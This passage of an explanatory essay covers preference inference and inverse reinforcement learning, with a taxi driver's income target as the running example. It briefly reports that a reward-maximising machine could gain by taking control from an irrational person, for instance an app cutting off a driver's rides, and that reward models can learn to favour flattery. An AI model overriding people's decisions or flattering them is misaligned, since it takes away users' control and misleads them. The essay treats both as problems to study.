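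In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count option x as better than option y for a person if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available, so they don't have to guess at hidden aims. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the absence of unverifiable assumptions about what lies behind the choices as an advantage. If the driver always picks 8.33 hours for $250 over 9.57 hours for $287, the criterion ranks the shorter shift higher and the adviser should leave the driver alone. If the driver picks the longer shift when planning in the morning and the shorter one in the evening, the criterion ranks neither shift above the other.

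The criterion is cautious, but it can never count a consistent choice as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, which might exclude choices by drivers who misread the fare table. Deciding which choices to exclude would again require a view about what counts as an error.

### Should preferences be the goal at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not treat people's preferences as the ultimate target. They doubt that people can compare all their values on one scale. They also think people construct preferences from values and reasons, most of which a ranking of options leaves out. The driver may stop at $250 because of a promise, a fear of debt or a habit, and a good adviser would respond differently to each. Rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. Tan and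 colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards suited to their role, negotiated by the people the systems affect.

Such standards might require an app that advises drivers to make accurate forecasts, explain its figures clearly, avoid bias towards the company's profits and leave the final decision to the driver. The app could do all of this without knowing whether the $250 target is a mistake.

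A defender of preference inference could reply that the problem returns when someone has to apply the standards. The app's designers must still decide whether it should congratulate the driver on reaching $250 or point out that the next hour looks good, and either message may influence whether the driver keeps working. The people who negotiate the standards also rely on their own preferences, and can be mistaken about them. Besides, a wish to make one's own decisions is a preference too, and an AI system could learn it along with the rest. Tan and colleagues can accept much of this, since an assistant that follows their standards would still need to learn what its user wants from a particular task.

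Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis gives a reason to want such standards even if inference improves. They point out that a machine built to maximise an irrational person's reward would gain by taking control away from that person, and that their mathematics does not yet include anything like self-determination. If an app classified the target as a mistake with certainty, it might stop offering the driver passengers after 8.29 hours on a bad day. A rule that lets the driver decide when to stop would prevent this, whether or not the classification was correct, and would cost at most about $5 over the two days.

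## How far does a wrong model of the driver distort the inferred aims?

A wrong model of how someone chooses can fit every recorded choice and still predict badly. The driver with the $250 target works 9.62 hours at $26 an hour and 8.33 hours at $30 an hour. An analyst who leaves targets out of the model could fit both days with the rule that hours equal 250 divided by the wage, which is an elasticity of −1.

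| Wage | Hours the driver works | Hours the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| $26 | 9.62 | 9.62 |
| $30 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| $34 | 8.67 | 7.35 |
| $40 | 10.20 | 6.25 |

A utility function in which the value of each extra dollar falls quickly produces almost the same rule, so the analyst would conclude that this driver has little use for money beyond $250. But at $40 an hour, the driver works past the target and makes $408, because even the less valuable dollars above it are worth the effort. If this driver's pay rose from $30 to $40 an hour, the analyst would expect them to work a quarter fewer hours, but they would work over a fifth more. The records in this example are faultless, so the error comes entirely from the wrong model of choice, whereas in New York the sign of the elasticity depended partly on how researchers counted breaks.

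### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the assumed choice rule can be before the inferred reward goes wrong too. Write f for the rule that the analyst assumes, g for the rule people actually follow, and R\* for their true reward. Each rule turns a reward into a policy. With unlimited data, the analyst sees the policy g(R\*) and settles on some reward R′ for which

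f(R′) = g(R\*)

The assumed rule is robust to the error if every such R′ is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. (The definition also includes some technical conditions, for instance that the analyst's rule could have produced the observed behaviour.) Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence: the weaker requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

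| Rule the analyst assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Noisy rationality, planning as if there will be no noise later | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best one most often | A wrong amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy (Rust's driver, who expects future noise) | No simple description | A wrong amount of noise |

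Suppose a driver heads for midtown after 60 per cent of drop-offs, the airport after 30 per cent and Harlem after 10 per cent. Midtown serves the driver's aims best and Harlem second best, but the driver often goes to the airport out of habit. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the driver chooses better options more often, will correctly rank midtown first but wrongly rank the airport above Harlem. If a parade then closes midtown, the analyst will wrongly identify the airport as the driver's best alternative.

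Assuming the wrong amount of noise may not change which option appears better for the driver at current fares, but it can when fares change. The earlier driver who carried on after 34 per cent of drop-offs seemed to value an hour at $40 or $44, depending on the assumed noise. At either value, going home correctly comes out ahead of another $12 trip. If the expected fare rose to $14, carrying on would come out ahead at $40 an hour, but going home still would at $44.

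### Small errors that do a lot of damage

None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. But the 2022 paper counted any inferred reward that wasn't equivalent to the true one as a failure, however small the difference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the distance between rewards. They remove the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, rescale what is left to a standard size, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order.

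If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, it is provably impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true aims. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities differ at all from the true ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result on transitions to any policy that can be derived from the optimal long-run values of actions. Analysts who estimate a driver's prospects from other drivers' trips will always have these probabilities slightly wrong.

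Ana, who cares only about money and has a discount factor of 0.9, shows how this happens. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.91. The analyst's model then can't rule out an extra taste worth +910 for the drive to the airport, −90 for half an hour in the queue and −1,000 for leaving, because with a factor of 0.91 these cancel exactly. With Ana's real factor they leave a remainder:

910 − 0.9 × 90 − 0.81 × 1,000 = 19

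An airport trip with half an hour in the queue is worth 27.4 to her, and the same hour and a half in town is worth about 40.7. A helper who used the mistaken reward would value the trip at 46.4 and so send her to the airport.

The example also shows how to avoid the problem. It requires tastes of around a thousand units in a job where a good fare is worth 40. If the tastes were as mild as Ben's, the remainder would be only 0.19. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. Economists restrict the rewards in this way when they estimate three or four weights. The analyst at the start of this section also restricted them, but in a way that excluded the true reward.

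Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour. If a choice rule responds smoothly to rewards, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards. For example, a driver with a faint liking for the east of the city behaves almost the same as one with an equally faint liking for the west. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because neither driver has much at stake, but the distance measure rescales the rewards and so ignores how weak the preferences are.

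Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured the error in the choice model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of a person's action to the assumed one. If a driver carries on 34 per cent of the time and the model's figure is 30 per cent, the divergence is about 0.004.

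They first prove a negative result. When actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, then for any set of records there is some true choice rule, as close to the assumed one as you like, that makes the estimated reward badly wrong. But that rule has to depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is an unlikely coincidence. Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards as the reward weights change, by at least an amount c. Then

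average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

A better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error, but halving the divergence lowers that maximum by only about 30 per cent. The guarantee can also be very weak. For example, with two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the general limit on the divergence is 200.

Inference was more accurate in simulations than the formulas guarantee. Hong and colleagues tested short-sighted and overconfident agents in three small grid worlds, and then used a game about landing a spacecraft. Ten people also played the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred landing site shrank. This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, and the model improved by moving straight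 towards the truth. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that it brings the model closer to the truth.

Skalse and Abate object that distances between weights can mislead. Doubling every weight changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while reversing the signs of some very small weights barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which shaping usually rules out. The two sets of results are compatible, because small errors in the model tend to cause only small errors in the inferred aims when the reward has a few well-chosen weights, but may cause larger ones when the reward is unrestricted.

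### When assuming rationality is worse than not learning

How much a wrong model distorts the inferred aims depends on the person's mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an inflated sense of control over chance. They used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. A program calculated the probability of each reward from up to 30 actions. Its score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

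An observer who treats all 64 rewards as equally likely scores about 4.2, and higher scores are worse. The program could do worse than that when it wrongly assumed noisy rationality. For comparison, an observer who is confident of the wrong answer and gives the true reward a one-in-a-thousand chance scores 6.9. In many cases, the program did much better when it knew the type of irrationality, even if it had the degree wrong.

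When the program had the right model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make people's aims easier to infer than perfect rationality did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward it had, so the program learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. The program's score, where lower is better, was 1.38 with seven steps, which is no better than guessing, 0.82 with five and 0.69 with three.

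The exception was a bias that made losses count for more than gains, which is the closest of the eight to having an income target. All the people were also simulated, and the advantage depends on knowing what kind of mistakes they make.

### Richer models of choice

Researchers have been modelling specific human mistakes for over a decade. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. In its model, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, so a nearby temptation can overturn an earlier plan. A naive person doesn't foresee this, while a sophisticated one does and may take a detour to avoid the temptation.

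In one test, someone went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a detour to reach the café. A standard model infers a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because it treated the detour as a likely attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54 per cent agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to half to be strong support, and the observers may themselves be wrong.

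Other models drop the assumption that people already know what is best for them. A new taxi driver, for example, may try several parts of the city before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer while someone is still learning. An observer who knows only that the learner's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks to zero can work out which action is best, but is not guaranteed to learn by how much. If a driver settles on the north stand, the observer may be unable to tell whether it pays $1 or $10 an hour more than the alternatives. If the learner is noisily rational and their estimates of the rewards approach the truth fast enough, an observer who knows the amount of noise can also recover the rewards up to an added constant, and therefore the size of the differences between them.

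A model may also need to include other people. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) argues that an action is informative only relative to what the person could have done instead, and finds that models must represent relationships to explain what observers infer about goals and costs. A driver who returns a shared cab early may be doing a brother a favour, but an analyst who doesn't know about the brother could mistake this for tiredness. The analyst can correct each such error by adding the missing factor to the model, but must first think of it.

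### Learning the mistakes from data

It would be easier if a computer could discover people's biases for itself. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven of the squares. One version of their method was given the person's goals in 7,000 examples, learned from these how the person planned, and then inferred the goals in 1,000 new examples. Another version was given none of the goals but started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly.

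They measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred goals. Across twelve kinds of simulated people, the share was 67 per cent when the method assumed perfect choice, 80 per cent when it assumed noisy rationality, and 90 per cent when it learned the biases from known goals. But the neural network used to model the person's planning was inaccurate. The table shows the results when the simulated people were perfect planners.

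| Method | Share of the possible reward | Actions predicted correctly in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning, assumes perfect choice | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learns the planning from known goals | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns both together, starting from near-perfect planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns both together, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that predicted actions best revealed almost nothing about what people wanted. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward fits any behaviour, given the right planner. The low prediction score for exact planning is partly an artefact, since several actions are often equally good and the method has no way to predict which one a person will take. Even so, an analyst who chose among the four models by their predictions would have picked the one that was worst at inferring what people wanted.

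Known goals help, but they are hard to find outside a simulation. A researcher could pay taxi drivers to reach the airport as fast as possible and study their errors. But we might learn little from those errors about how the same drivers decide when to go home, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Keeping several models, asking and intervening

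An analyst who can't choose between models can keep more than one. For the $250 driver, the target model and the simple rule fit the first two days equally well, so those days don't change the models' relative probabilities. At $40 an hour, one predicts 10.2 hours and the other 6.25. Reporting both predictions is more useful than averaging them, which gives about 8.2 hours, a figure neither model predicts.

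*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies this idea on a larger scale. A language model writes many short programs that might describe someone's behaviour, such as "go home once the takings reach $250", and Bayesian inference gives more weight to those that match the record. The method can predict behaviour without assuming that people plan well, but the program doesn't show whether the driver wants the target or would rather not have it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) instead keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language and updates their probabilities during a conversation.

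Questions can reveal misunderstandings that behaviour doesn't show. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), a person asks a robot for something while holding false beliefs about what it will do. A language model sees the plan the person expects the robot to follow and asks questions to find the goals the person took for granted. But the person is played by another language model, which has more information about those goals than the questioner, whereas a real taxi driver may not know why $250 feels like enough.

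People can also correct a model's explanation of their choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to reduce thousands of possible features to a few that people can discuss. Feedback in ordinary language consistently made people more willing to endorse the result, and sometimes made predictions more accurate. Greater endorsement doesn't by itself show greater accuracy, since people may endorse a flattering account of themselves.

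An analyst who can change the person's circumstances can choose the most informative ones. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first observe an expert in each available environment, then return to whichever would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally useful reward. The proofs assume that the expert is noisily rational with a known amount of noise. If that assumption is wrong, an extra error remains, proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

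Another day at $28 an hour would not help distinguish the two models of the $250 driver, because both predict 8.93 hours of work. At $40 an hour, their predictions would differ by almost four hours. The $40 day should come as a surprise, because a driver who knew about it in advance might set a higher target.

### Can language models infer what people want?

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about human behaviour, so they might supply the missing model of the person. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions from models of the GPT-4o generation with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational decisions than people made. But their inferences about other people's preferences agreed closely with human inferences, apparently because people also expect others to act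 rationally. So a language model's inferences about a taxi driver could match those of most human observers and be wrong in the same way.

Later researchers combined language models with explicit inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) had language models propose what someone might prefer and judge how likely each preference made the person's movements between restaurants. An explicit calculation then updated the probability of each preference. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) asked a language model to state how a user would trade off the features of a product, then revised the estimate as the user made choices. Showing the language model the past choices and asking it to predict the next one was never significantly more accurate than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

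That revision is important because the initial judgements may contradict one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six language models for numerical judgements of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much someone would pay. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An assistant that fitted a utility function to such answers would model the language model's errors along with the person's wants.

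Inferring preferences from conversation also gives mixed results. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that language models can generally uncover a user's unstated preferences, but that their success varied considerably with the task. The users were again simulated. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compares language models that recommend flights with an ideal Bayesian assistant, and checks their beliefs about the user separately from their recommendations. This is useful because an assistant can recommend the right flight while misunderstanding why the user wants it.

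Language models can also serve as test subjects, since a researcher can tell them what to value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in strategic games and jointly estimated what the models valued and how imperfectly they chose. Different instructions led to recognisably different priorities, but the estimated weights varied between models and between games. This check is valuable because nobody can give a taxi driver a known set of values, but it doesn't show that the method would work on people.

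### What current systems learn from

Some of today's AI systems, such as recommendation systems, rely heavily on observed behaviour. As Evans and colleagues noted in 2015, social networks choose what to show people based on their past behaviour, and a system that treats every click as a sign of what someone values will mistake temptation for preference.

Chatbots first learn from behaviour by predicting text that people wrote, which copies how the writers behave without estimating their aims. To make the models helpful, developers then rely mainly on people's judgements of which answer is better, and on written principles that another model applies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this similar in spirit to inverse reinforcement learning. The method by Wiliński and colleagues is closer to the original idea of inverse reinforcement learning because it estimates a reward from example answers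 alone.

Ratings avoid some of the problems in this section. A rater who compares two finished answers doesn't have to plan ahead, so the analyst needs neither a discount factor nor transition probabilities. But the usual method still assumes that raters are noisily rational. If they prefer the better answer more often than not, the method puts each pair in the right order. If they choose a flattering answer over a better one 60 per cent of the time, the estimated reward will favour flattery, and more ratings of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.
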